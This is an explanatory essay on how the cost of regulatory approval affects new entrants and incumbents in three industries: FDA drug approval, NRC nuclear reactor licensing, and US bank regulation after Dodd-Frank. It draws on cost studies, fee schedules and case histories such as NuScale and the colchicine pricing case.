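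Congress made a bigger difference for rare diseases, where a fixed cost is hardest to recover. A 1983 law gave companies that developed drugs for them a tax credit, originally half the cost of clinical testing, and barred the FDA from approving a similar drug for the same condition for seven years. Danzon and Keuffel report that the number of these drugs grew more than fivefold between 1979 and 1998, while the number of other drugs less than doubled. Some companies exploited the law by seeking approval for one small use of a drug with a large market. Still, the increase is decent evidence that the cost of approval had been keeping drugs off the market.

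It also influenced which markets newcomers entered. All 13 of the drugs that Odouard and colleagues studied had rare-disease status, which also exempts a drug from the application fee. Half of the 46 new drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, according to RTTNews' *Novel Drugs Approved By The FDA In 2025*. A start-up can run a small trial and sell to a few specialist clinics on its own, but it would find it much harder to test a heart drug on thousands of people and then persuade large numbers of family doctors to prescribe it.

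### Selling the drug before it is finished

A small company with a promising drug for a common disease can usually sell itself to a larger firm, or license the drug to one in return for payments and a share of the sales. *Economics of Pharmaceutical Industry*, a summary of academic research, describes small firms as the source of a growing number of new drugs, which they often hand over to experienced companies for late trials, regulatory review and marketing.

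Suppose a drug has an even chance of approval and its remaining trials will cost $200 million. A large company with salespeople already in place could earn $1 billion from it, and the start-up could earn $700 million. The drug is then worth $300 million to the large company (half of $1 billion, minus the trials) and $150 million to the start-up. Both gain if the start-up sells the drug to the large company at any price in between.

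If a new rule adds $100 million to the cost of the trials, those values fall to $200 million and $50 million. The large company pays the extra cost but offers less for the drug. If several large companies are bidding, the price falls by about the full $100 million, so the start-up has in effect paid for the rule. The start-up remains in business and may still make a profit. This market therefore lets firms enter research even when they could never afford the trials themselves.

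Even companies that launch a drug themselves often do not keep it. The IQVIA Institute followed 176 small companies that had launched new drugs in the United States over the previous decade. Larger firms had bought 58 of them, and another 21 had licensed out their drug and continued with other projects. Only 69 had kept the drug and stayed independent.

So start-ups can still enter the industry by developing drugs, although its later stages are more concentrated. This is much better for patients than a closed industry, because the drugs still get made. But a start-up that sells its drug does not become a rival to the buyer. If the buyer already makes a competing treatment, it may pay extra for the chance to delay the new one or charge more for both.

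### Generic rivals and the regulator

A 1984 American law lowered the cost of getting a generic drug approved by letting the company rely on the original safety and efficacy trials and prove only that its copy was equivalent. Generics rose from 19% of American prescriptions that year to 80% in 2011, though their low prices kept them to 27% of spending. Danzon and Keuffel note that state laws and insurers also encouraged pharmacists to substitute generics, so the approval rule was not the only cause of the increase.

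Biosimilars, which are copies of biologics (drugs made from living cells), need more testing than ordinary generics. Developing one can cost up to $300 million and take nine years, according to a McKinsey estimate cited in a Senate HELP Committee document. According to the same document, only 12 biosimilars are in development for the 118 biologics due to lose patent protection over the next decade.

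A brand-name drug company can also try to make approval harder for its generic rivals. Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take an action, such as requiring more tests before it approves a generic. Suppose a drug earns the company $300 million a year and a petition costs $500,000 in scientific and legal work. A month's delay is worth $25 million, so the petition breaks even on average if it has a one-in-fifty chance of causing one.

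In one such case, the FTC sued ViroPharma, the maker of the antibiotic Vancocin, in 2017. It accused the company of sending the FDA 43 filings and bringing three lawsuits to delay generic versions. The FDA had rejected the company's petition in 2012 and approved generics the same day. The courts dismissed the FTC's case because the conduct had ended years before the FTC sued, and they did not decide whether the filings had been an abuse.

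In 2007 Congress told the FDA not to delay a generic because of a petition unless public health required it, and set a deadline for answering petitions, which is now 150 days. The legal scholars Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti later found that the FDA turned down 92% of the petitions it received under this law between 2011 and 2015. A high failure rate would be expected if companies filed mainly for delay, but it could also mean that they were careful to raise every possible safety concern. The FDA has reported to Congress that petitions have delayed only a small number of generics since the law changed. Companies do use petitions to delay generics, but the tactic probably works less often than it used to.

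People have used colchicine against gout for centuries, and because it was on sale before 1938, several American companies were making it without FDA approval. In 2006 the agency announced a campaign to get old, unapproved drugs tested or off the market. URL Pharma ran a trial on fewer than 200 patients and won approval for its version, Colcrys, in 2009. The FDA gave the company three years of exclusive rights for gout and seven for a rare inherited disease. In 2010 it ordered the other companies to stop selling their unapproved pills.

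Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010 that the price rose from 9 cents a pill to $4.85. For someone taking two pills a day, the annual cost rose from about $66 to more than $3,500. URL Pharma had paid for a trial that its competitors had not, and it profited because the regulator then removed them from the market. The company's intention is fairly easy to infer, since it also sued its competitors to get them off the market, but it was responding to an incentive that the government had deliberately created.

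Patients did benefit from the trial, which showed that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high one and caused much less diarrhoea. The FDA also added warnings about dangerous combinations with other drugs. It would almost certainly have been cheaper for the government to pay for the same trial directly and let every manufacturer use the results.

### What the public got in return

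Thalidomide, the usual argument for strict approval, is an awkward argument for the 1962 amendments because the FDA officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug under the old law, which already covered safety. The amendments did more to establish whether drugs worked. They applied to products that the FDA had approved since 1938, so existing companies did not get an exemption like the one tobacco companies got in 2009. Expert panels reviewed about 3,400 of these products, and the FDA eventually found roughly 1,000 ineffective. That is a much higher share than in Peltzman's figures, perhaps because the reviewed products included many combinations and variants of older drugs, while Peltzman counted only new active ingredients.

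Everyone who might take a drug benefits from knowing whether it works, but no patient or family doctor could find out alone. A company selling the drug has a reason to stop testing once the results are good enough. Danzon and Keuffel therefore regard drug testing as a public good that an expert agency can provide more efficiently than the market. The FDA still uses its power to refuse, and in 2025 it sent 19 letters declining to approve 18 new drugs, according to the agency's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*.

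It is harder to judge how much testing and delay is worth having. A regulator has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one, because patients injured by a drug can often be identified, while those who die waiting for one usually cannot. Danzon and Keuffel cite studies of the faster reviews after 1992, which found that any extra harm from dangerous drugs was small compared with the benefit of getting treatments sooner. If so, at least some of the earlier delay, which was hardest on companies the FDA did not know, harmed patients more than it protected them.

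## Reactor licensing: case histories and cost records

The American drug industry attracted thousands of new firms despite the rising cost of approval. The nuclear industry, which also needs a regulator's permission, almost stopped building. From the mid-1970s until 2008, no American utility ordered a reactor that it later finished. The companies that made and owned reactors mostly did not prosper during those decades, so costly approval does not always protect the firms already in a market.

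### The routes to a licence

A company that wants to build a power reactor in the United States needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975. Under the oldest route, Part 50 of the federal rules, the company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design, then for an operating licence with the final design.

This route is risky because the company spends most of its money before the second decision. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant in New York in the 1980s for more than $5 billion, but the county refused to help plan an evacuation. By the time the NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, the company had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never sold power commercially.

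The NRC added a second route, Part 52, in the same year. A designer can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and a utility can then apply for a combined licence to build and run it without reopening the questions that the certification settled. This reduces the risk that a utility finishes a plant and is then refused permission to run it. But the designer pays for a detailed review, possibly before it has a customer, and a builder who departs from the approved design may need an amendment. When NuScale applied in 2016, a certification lasted 15 years, according to NEI's *NuScale Makes History with Filing for SMR Design Approval*.

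Both routes were designed around reactors cooled by ordinary water. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that suit any reactor technology, and these rules, Part 53, were in place by June 2026. Applicants can choose Part 53 instead of the older rules. It offers the same permits and licences, and the main change is how a developer shows that a reactor is safe.

### What the NRC charges

The NRC bills applicants for its staff's time. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the ordinary rate at $337 an hour, which is a budget of $788.9 million divided by the 2.34 million hours that staff spend directly on reviews, inspections and similar work. Because the budget includes overheads, the rate can rise when the agency shrinks. In 2026 it rose from $318, mainly because resignations left fewer staff hours to spread the overheads over.

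Applicants with advanced reactors pay $154 an hour, which covers only the salaries and benefits of staff who work directly on reactor safety. A review that takes 100,000 hours therefore costs them $15.4 million instead of $33.7 million, plus the cost of any outside contractors. The NRC has also capped the total fee for each application it accepts from October 2026:

| Approval | Ordinary cap | Cap for advanced reactors |
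|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | $18.3 million | $10.0 million |
| Operating licence | $21.7 million | $10.7 million |
| Certification of a new design | $33.6 million | $17.0 million |
| Combined licence, no earlier approvals | $30.1 million | $14.6 million |
| Combined licence, certified design | $21.0 million | $10.4 million |
| Combined licence, certified design and approved site | $15.0 million | $7.7 million |
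| Renewal of a reactor licence | $5.4 million | none |
| Restart of a closed reactor | $3.1 million | none |

These fees favour designers who expect to sell many reactors. At the ordinary caps, a certified design saves about $9 million in fees on each combined licence, so the savings don't cover the certification fee until the fourth plant. The caps also show how much less work it takes to keep an old reactor running than to approve a new one.

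Every operating reactor also pays an annual fee, which is $5.55 million in 2026. This comes to about 70 cents per megawatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time, and $1.41 per megawatt-hour for a reactor half that size. Small modular reactors have their own sliding scale.

The NRC divides a fixed total in annual fees among all the reactors, which gives owners a small reason to want more competitors. The Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined the reactors sharing the fee in 2026, bringing their number to 95. If the other 94 had shared the same total without it, each would have paid about $59,000 more.

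### NuScale's approval and its first customer

NuScale, an Oregon company, wanted to make small reactors in a factory and install several at each site. It began talking to the NRC years before it applied. By the time it applied, it had paid more than $11 million for 43,000 hours of NRC staff time, according to a passage quoted in the comments on Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*.

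NuScale's application ran to more than 12,000 pages, with another 2 million pages of supporting material for the NRC to inspect. The company said in a 2020 statement on Business Wire that it had spent over $500 million and 2 million labour hours developing the information for the application. Few start-ups could have raised that much money on their own. NuScale had the backing of Fluor, a large engineering company, and the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* credits the approval to more than $400 million in federal funding for small reactors since 2014.

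Regulator fees were clearly a small part of the $500 million cost. The first phase of the formal review took another 115,000 hours, which would be about $29 million at the average hourly rate NuScale had paid before applying. Including the fees from before the application, the total would be roughly $40 million, or 8% of the $500 million. The later phases would have added to this.

The NRC finished its safety review of NuScale's design in August 2020, within the planned 42 months. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) describes NuScale's application as unfinished when it arrived. NuScale had not completed the required piping design or finished testing a valve in the emergency cooling system, and the test results forced it to change the design during the review. Other changes addressed the risk that boron, which helps stop the nuclear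 reaction, would spread unevenly through the cooling water and let the reaction restart after a shutdown. A careful designer would have wanted to solve these problems even without a regulator.

Some of the work was the NRC's fault. It gave NuScale no estimate of the review's total cost, and it exceeded its own internal estimates. It divided the work among specialists who did not always know how much their part mattered to safety. The usual way of reviewing a plant's electrical supply, for example, made little sense for a reactor that could shut down safely without one. NuScale complained that the burden had grown from one applicant to the next and asked for a formal appeals process. The NRC replied that companies could already take disagreements to senior officials, and that a new process would require time and money from both sides.

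The NRC certified the design in January 2023. Wesoff pointed out in *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* that the design had by then fallen behind NuScale's plans. The certificate covered a 50-megawatt reactor, but the company wanted to build six 77-megawatt ones in Idaho for a group of utilities called UAMPS. NuScale needed another approval for the larger version, which it received in 2025.

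Finding customers was a bigger problem. The expected price of the plant's electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, which Wesoff attributed to inflation, interest rates and more expensive materials. The plant's estimated construction cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, an increase eight times what NuScale said it had spent preparing its application. UAMPS and NuScale cancelled the project in November 2023 because too few utilities had signed up to buy the power.

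Licensing may have contributed indirectly, because a faster review might have let NuScale sign construction contracts before the inflation of 2021 and 2022. But even with an approved design, the utilities could buy power elsewhere rather than pay $89 per megawatt-hour.

### Separating fees from engineering, delay and redesign

Estimates of the cost of licensing a reactor often include the cost of designing it. In 2015, Anna Bradford responded to people who had taken a government presentation to mean that NRC approval cost $800 million, in a post on the NRC's blog titled *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*. The figure was for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a gas-cooled design, and most of it was for the developer's own engineering and testing. Designers of recent large reactors had paid the NRC about $50 million to $75 million for certification. One developer of a small reactor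 had already invested about $300 million, including $4 million in NRC fees, although it had not yet applied.

Bradford was defending her own agency, and low fees do not prove that regulation is cheap, because the NRC also decides what evidence a developer must pay to produce. If a company spends $500 million on engineering, regulation has added $50 million if the company would have spent $450 million anyway, or $250 million if it would have been satisfied with half as much testing. NuScale's accounts do not show how much regulation added, because nobody knows what the company would have done without a regulator. Buyers, insurers and lenders would still have demanded some proof that the reactor worked.

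Newcomers with unfamiliar technology face an extra cost. Rod Adams, the founder of a failed reactor company, wrote in reply to Bradford that a developer might have to pay $5,600 an hour to teach a class of 20 regulators how its reactor works. Later applicants with similar designs benefit from that education without paying for it. The FDA's unfamiliarity with new drug companies is a similar problem, except that here the newcomer is billed for the regulators' education.

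Delay can cost far more than fees once construction has begun. A company that has borrowed $5 billion at 7% interest and spent it on a half-built plant would pay about $29 million in interest for each month of delay, nearly as much as the maximum fee for a combined licence. A start-up waiting for a design review pays less interest because it has borrowed less, but it has no other reactors bringing in money.

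Redesign during construction is even worse, because the company pays for the same work twice while interest accumulates. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC ordered changes to equipment and emergency plans, including at plants already under construction. Part 52 was supposed to prevent this by settling the design first, but it created a different problem at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 2012, workers there installed steel reinforcement that did not match the licensed design, and they had to wait for corrections and a license amendment before pouring the concrete. The fee for such an amendment is now capped at $707,000. The half-built plant above would accrue about $960,000 in interest every day, so waiting a week for the amendment would cost more than nine times the maximum fee.

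### What cost studies attribute to regulation

In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff compared nuclear plants with coal plants, which the same utilities were building with similar labour and materials. He found that the real cost of building nuclear capacity rose by 142% between the end of 1971 and the end of 1978, while that of coal capacity rose by 68%. Factors specific to nuclear power therefore raised its cost by about 44% relative to coal. Komanoff, a critic of nuclear power, mostly blamed tighter safety standards. The comparison probably understates the total effect of regulation, because coal plants also had to meet new pollution rules.

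*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than to reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. These causes are hard to separate completely, because safety rules can also create supervision work and leave workers waiting for inspectors.

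Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared 349 reactors in seven countries. Construction costs rose much more slowly in France than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell by about half. The figures exclude interest and therefore much of the cost of delay. Critics also questioned the Korean data because the industry supplied it without an independent audit.

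Both countries regulated reactors, but in each, unlike in the United States, a single state-controlled utility ordered similar reactors one after another. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) compared France with the United States and found that builders learned from earlier reactors only when the same engineering firm had built the same model. Building fewer designs at once also shortened construction. American utilities had ordered many different designs from different firms, so they would probably have paid more than the French even under French rules.

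Cheap construction can also hide safety problems. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. France lost much of its cost advantage when it tried a new design after a long gap in construction. The Flamanville 3 reactor took 17 years to build and cost about four times the original estimate.

### Did licensing consolidate the industry?

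By the late 1960s, before the steepest rise in regulatory costs, four American companies made nearly all of the country's large reactors: Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox. One reason so few companies dominated this early is that Westinghouse and General Electric had sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars, losses that smaller companies could not have afforded.

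The number of American reactor suppliers fell further only after orders had stopped. The French company Framatome took over Babcock & Wilcox's nuclear business around 1990. The Swiss-Swedish company ABB bought Combustion Engineering, whose nuclear business became part of Westinghouse in 2000. General Electric merged its nuclear business with Hitachi's in 2007. Expensive licensing may have hastened these deals by reducing orders, but the remaining suppliers did not get a profitable market to themselves. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after losing billions of dollars on new plants in Georgia and South Carolina.

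The World Nuclear Association counted 101 utilities with at least a minority stake in an operating US nuclear plant in 1991 and 87 at the end of 1999. Most companies that ran reactors had only one or two. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, reported that three companies had come to control more than a third of nuclear capacity. Reactors' operating performance improved by about 10%, mostly because they spent less time shut down.

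NRC rules probably gave large owners some advantage, since they could share compliance staff and experience across several plants. But those rules were already in place when ownership was widely spread. The restructuring of electricity markets fits the timing of the consolidation much better.

France and South Korea complicate the claim that costly licensing causes concentration. Both built reactors more cheaply than the United States, yet both had more concentrated industries. Each government had chosen a single national utility.

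### Why the industry shrank

American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year before 1973 and by less than 3% a year for the following decade or so. Over ten years, demand nearly doubles at 7% annual growth but rises by only 28% at 2.5%. Utilities had ordered reactors in the expectation that the faster growth would continue, and they eventually cancelled more than a hundred. Orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the decline, although it made the remaining plants more expensive and less popular.

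The second attempt gives a better test of how much licensing mattered. According to the NRC's 2022 review, the agency had completed combined licence reviews for 14 new reactors. Utilities finished two, at Vogtle, for about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. They abandoned two more, half-built, in South Carolina in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. They have not built the other ten, even though the licensing costs were already sunk.

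Cheap natural gas was a large part of the reason. Its average price fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012, the year Vogtle got its licence. A utility that had applied for a reactor licence when gas was expensive could now build a gas plant instead, sooner and with much less risk.

Electricity buyers usually do not care which plant their power came from, so the price of other sources limits what nuclear plants can charge, as in the earlier example of a close substitute. This is why costly regulation did not make the nuclear incumbents rich. If it raised anyone's profits, the most likely beneficiaries were the owners of coal and gas plants. State regulators let many utilities charge customers for expensive reactors but refused to let them recover billions of dollars in costs. In the competitive markets that followed, cheap gas lowered the price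 of nuclear power too. Owners closed 13 reactors between 2013 and 2022, some after failed repairs and many because they were losing money.

There is little evidence that incumbents wanted licensing to be slow. The industry's trade association campaigned for years to speed it up. Incumbents did gain some protection from the NRC's "backfit" rule, which generally makes the agency justify the cost of new requirements before imposing them on plants that already have permits. The rule also protects a newcomer once it has started building.

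The incumbents' position has improved since data centres began to raise demand for electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, not the one that melted down, so that the owner could restart it. New reactors take years to license and build, and existing ones are worth more in the meantime. Slow licensing may therefore be helping incumbents now, although it did not make them rich before.

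Stricter rules probably made serious accidents less likely, but the public may not have gained overall, because a utility that gave up on a reactor often burned coal instead. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. A regulator that considers only reactor safety would miss such deaths.

### The reforms since 2024

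The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 created the reduced hourly rate for advanced reactors, and taxpayers cover most of the difference from the full rate. At the current caps, the reduced rate saves a developer about $8 million on a construction permit and $11 million on an operating licence. The combined saving is about 4% of what NuScale spent preparing its application, so the cut helps a start-up but doesn't remove the main expense.

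President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order, telling the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on new reactors within 18 months. The order also called for the fee caps. The NRC must absorb any cost above a cap unless the applicant caused it, for example by asking the agency to pause the review. Some commenters on the rule feared that staff would be reluctant to pursue problems that might push a review over its cap. The NRC disagreed, arguing that the caps would encourage staff to find important problems early.

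The NRC has since changed how it reviews applications. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July. In October the NRC issued a final rule that makes it easier to reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy or War Department has authorised, which favours companies with government demonstration projects. In November it narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to important issues such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026).

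Reviews have become faster. In September 2026 the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, a permit to build a small General Electric-Hitachi reactor. The review took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). In November the agency approved construction of four reactors designed by X-energy, a newer company, at a chemical plant in Texas, and again met its 18-month schedule (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). The Texas permit was the third the agency had issued that year for building an advanced reactor (NRC, 2026).

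These times are not directly comparable with NuScale's 42 months, because a construction permit can be granted on the basis of a preliminary design and both projects still need operating licences. Some of the work will come later, when the companies will have more money at risk.

The permits also leave open who will pay. In September, the Tennessee Valley Authority had set no construction date and was still negotiating how to share the costs of a first-of-its-kind plant. Dow, which owns the chemical plant, expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and says it must first judge whether the project is affordable.

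TerraPower, a start-up founded by Bill Gates, has a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and officially began building it in April 2026. In September it parted ways with Bechtel, its main contractor, according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026). Meadows (2026) reported in *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* that the two companies had failed to agree on terms for the next phase and that TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October. TerraPower said construction would stay on schedule.

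## Bank regulation after 2008: compliance surveys and studies of entry and size thresholds

After 2008, American bank regulation became stricter in steps as a bank grew, whereas a reactor start-up needs the same kinds of licence as General Electric. Small banks therefore escaped many of the new duties, and growing banks had a reason to stay small. Researchers also have far more data on banks than on the few companies that build reactors, because the United States has thousands of banks that file detailed accounts every quarter.

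### What the rules required, and of which banks

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 to make another financial crisis less likely and to avoid having to rescue banks that were too big to fail. The law also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes rules for mortgages and other consumer lending. Many of the duties began at a particular size, measured by a bank's total assets, which are mostly its loans and investments. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, lists the main ones:

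| Assets above | Main duties that began there |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | CFPB examinations, a cap on debit-card fees, annual stress tests |
| $50 billion | Extra capital and liquidity requirements, further stress tests, a yearly plan for winding the bank up if it fails |
| $250 billion | Stricter versions of the capital and liquidity requirements |

In a stress test, a bank forecasts its losses in an imagined recession. The debit-card cap limits the fee a bank can charge a shop when a customer pays by debit card to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price. On a $50 purchase, that is 23.5 cents, about half the previous average.

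Regulators also adopted Basel III, an international agreement that required banks to hold more capital. Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The requirement probably mattered less to small banks, because most already had plenty of capital. *The State and Fate of Community Banking* (Lux and Greene, 2015) cites capital of 10.5% of assets for banks with less than $1 billion in assets, and these banks had held about as much long before Basel III.

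Small banks had to follow many of the new consumer rules, but with exemptions. In *Financing Main Street*, testimony to Congress, Gordon (2015) pointed out that small lenders were exempt from most of the rules on managing existing mortgages and had more freedom in deciding who could afford a mortgage. Gordon worked for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that defended the law.

### What small banks report spending

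State bank supervisors survey small banks every year about their compliance costs. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) used answers from 469 banks with less than $10 billion in assets to measure these costs as a share of non-interest expenses, such as salaries and buildings. In 2014, compliance averaged 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets and 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion.

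Compliance costs averaged $163,800 at the smallest banks and $1.8 million at the largest in the sample. A purely fixed cost would have been the same for both. The largest banks spent 11 times as much on compliance, but these figures imply that their running costs were about 33 times as high. At that rate, compliance costs rise by about 60% each time a bank doubles in size.

The St. Louis Fed found no sign that larger banks spend a smaller share on compliance because they comply less well. It checked supervisors' confidential ratings of each bank's management, which tended to be better at larger banks.

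Siems and Ross, in *Too Small to Scale*, used ten years of the same survey, from 2015 to 2024, and divided the banks into quarters by size. The table gives the range over those years of the share of each type of expense that went on compliance:

| Expense | Smallest quarter of banks | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11–15.5% | 6–10% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22% | 10–14% |
| Consultants | 50–64% | 19–30% |
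| Lawyers | 17–31% | 14–21% |

The gap was statistically significant every year for staff and consistent for every expense category except legal. The economy-wide payroll data showed the opposite pattern among smaller firms, perhaps because even the smallest bank must follow basic rules on lending, deposits and money laundering.

These are bankers' own estimates, and much of the work is hard to classify. A clerk who checks a borrower's income is complying with a mortgage rule, but a careful lender would check it anyway. Siems and Ross acknowledge that one banker may count the same work as compliance and another as ordinary operations. Bankers also know that legislators read the results, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

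Exaggeration alone would not explain the gap between small and large banks. If every bank reported twice its true costs, the smallest would still spend three times the share that the largest do. The comparison is misleading only if small banks exaggerate more than large ones, or if the small banks that respond are the ones with the most to complain about. The St. Louis Fed mentions both possibilities.

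The surveys are less useful for judging Dodd-Frank because they began after the law passed and cover all regulation, including rules that are decades old. They also leave out banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so they can't show how a small-town bank compares with JPMorgan.

### Evidence from banks' accounts

Banks have less room to exaggerate in their accounts than in surveys, but the accounts do not list compliance costs separately. *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act* (Hogan 2019) summarises a study by Hogan and Scott Burns of whether banks' total running costs rose after 2010. They estimated an increase of $64.5 billion a year, with a range of $58.7 billion to $86.1 billion. The percentage increase was larger at banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

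The timing suggests that regulation was at least part of the cause. Non-salary spending, such as fees for lawyers and consultants, jumped once, after the law passed. Salaries rose later, in step with the number of rules in force. But the law applied to every bank in some way, so Hogan and Burns had no unaffected group for comparison. Large banks' legal costs, for instance, rose by $12.4 billion a year, and some of that was probably for lawsuits over their conduct before the crisis.

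McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), however, found in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* that running costs at banks with less than $1 billion in assets did not rise significantly relative to assets between 2007 and 2013. They noted that savings elsewhere could have hidden an increase in compliance costs. They also cited a survey in which the typical community bank's compliance staff grew from one person to two in the three years after the law.

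One more employee is too small a change to notice in national averages, but it matters to a very small bank. Lux and Greene cite a Minneapolis Fed estimate that hiring two more people would make a third of banks with less than $50 million in assets unprofitable. There were 682 banks of that size in 2014, about one in nine banks.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, compared banks that had more than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010 with somewhat smaller ones. Although the larger banks faced more new duties, their spending on lawyers, auditors, consultants and staff did not rise significantly more than the smaller banks' spending. Alvero and colleagues warned that the comparison probably understates the cost of the rules, because some banks avoided the duties by staying small and because the cost of holding more capital is not recorded as an expense.

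### Market share before and after the law

Even if compliance costs small banks more, they may not have lost much business because of it. Lux and Greene tracked the market share of community banks, which they defined as banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Community banks lost 6% of their share of US bank assets between mid-2006 and mid-2010, and more than 12% between mid-2010 and mid-2014. The loss was 19% for those with less than $1 billion. Lux and Greene concluded that complex and poorly coordinated regulation was speeding up consolidation.

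Their own figures for a longer period make this less convincing. Community banks' share fell from 41% in 1994 to 18% in 2014, shrinking by an average of about 15% every four years. The decline after Dodd-Frank was therefore no faster than usual, and the crisis years were the exception. Gordon made the same objection, noting that the share had risen briefly in the two or three years before 2010 and then returned to its old trend.

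Gordon also argued that the law could not have had an effect so quickly, because the CFPB opened a year after the law passed and its first important rules took effect only in January 2014. This argument is weaker because Hogan and Burns found that banks started paying lawyers and consultants before the rules arrived.

The definition of a community bank also exaggerates the decline. A community bank that does well enough to pass $10 billion in assets stops counting as one, so its assets appear as a loss for the group. The number of banks above that line rose from 73 in 1994 to 100 in 2014, partly because inflation and economic growth made banks larger in dollar terms.

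Dodd-Frank does not seem to have protected the five largest banks, which had the heaviest duties under it. Their share of assets grew by 18% during the crisis, at the expense of other large banks, some of which failed, but it hardly changed in the four years after the law. Most of the share that community banks lost in those four years therefore went to larger banks outside the top five.

### Why so few people start banks

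The number of new banks has fallen much more sharply than small banks' market share. Americans started an average of 185 banks a year from 1960 to 2006, but fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024 (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, 2026). The only new bank in 2013 was the Bank of Bird-in-Hand, which serves an Amish community in Pennsylvania. Its founders said the application process had become much longer and more intensive.

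The drop in new bank openings has done more to shrink the industry than failures and mergers have. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that banks disappeared at about the usual rate during and after the crisis. In their simulation, the number of banks would have fallen by 269 between 2007 and 2013 if new banks had kept opening at a more typical rate. It actually fell by 836.

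New regulation may have discouraged new banks from opening, but so may the weak economy and near-zero interest rates. Low rates are especially bad for a new bank, because it has no older loans that still pay higher rates. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tried to separate these causes. They used data on about 3,100 counties since 1976 to estimate how the chance of a new bank opening depended on interest rates, population, income and similar conditions. They also allowed for a shift after 2010 that these conditions could not explain.

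Their model predicts 136 new banks for 2006. With 2013 economic conditions and no shift, it predicts 34, so at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any new regulation. But with 2006 conditions and the shift, it predicts only 9, so the shift alone could have caused a 94% decline.

These percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause could have stopped the same bank from opening. The weak economy alone would have cut the number of new banks to a quarter, and the shift alone would have cut it to about a sixteenth. Together they would have cut it from 136 to about 2. Adams and Gramlich could not tell how much of the shift was due to regulation, because investors had also become more aware of the risks of banking. Their estimate for regulation alone ranges from zero to 93%. It is therefore misleading to cite their paper as evidence that regulation caused only a quarter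 of the decline.

McCord and colleagues doubted that low interest rates were the main explanation. Small banks' income from lending after the crisis was similar to what it had been after the 2001 recession, when many more banks opened. Later events support their doubts, since only nine banks opened in 2023 even though the Federal Reserve raised its main rate above 5% that year.

In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, extended the period in which a new bank needs extra capital and more frequent examinations from three years to seven. Adams and Gramlich showed that existing banks, which the rule didn't cover, also opened far fewer branches in new areas at about the same time, so the rule can't fully explain why so few new banks opened. The FDIC went back to three years in 2016, and new banks remained rare.

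Jones and colleagues think the main cause is technology. When customers had to visit a branch, a town without a good bank was an opportunity for someone to start one. Now a large bank can serve the same town through a phone app. Using a model with data from 1960 to 2023, they find that spending on information technology had a larger effect than regulation, interest rates or population changes.

That result is plausible but fairly fragile. Jones and colleagues measure technology by the whole country's spending on computers and software, which has grown enormously since 1960, so anything else that changed steadily over those decades could look like an effect of technology. When they added the share of customers who bank online or by phone, technology spending no longer had a statistically significant effect. Online banking seemed to discourage new banks, which fits their explanation.

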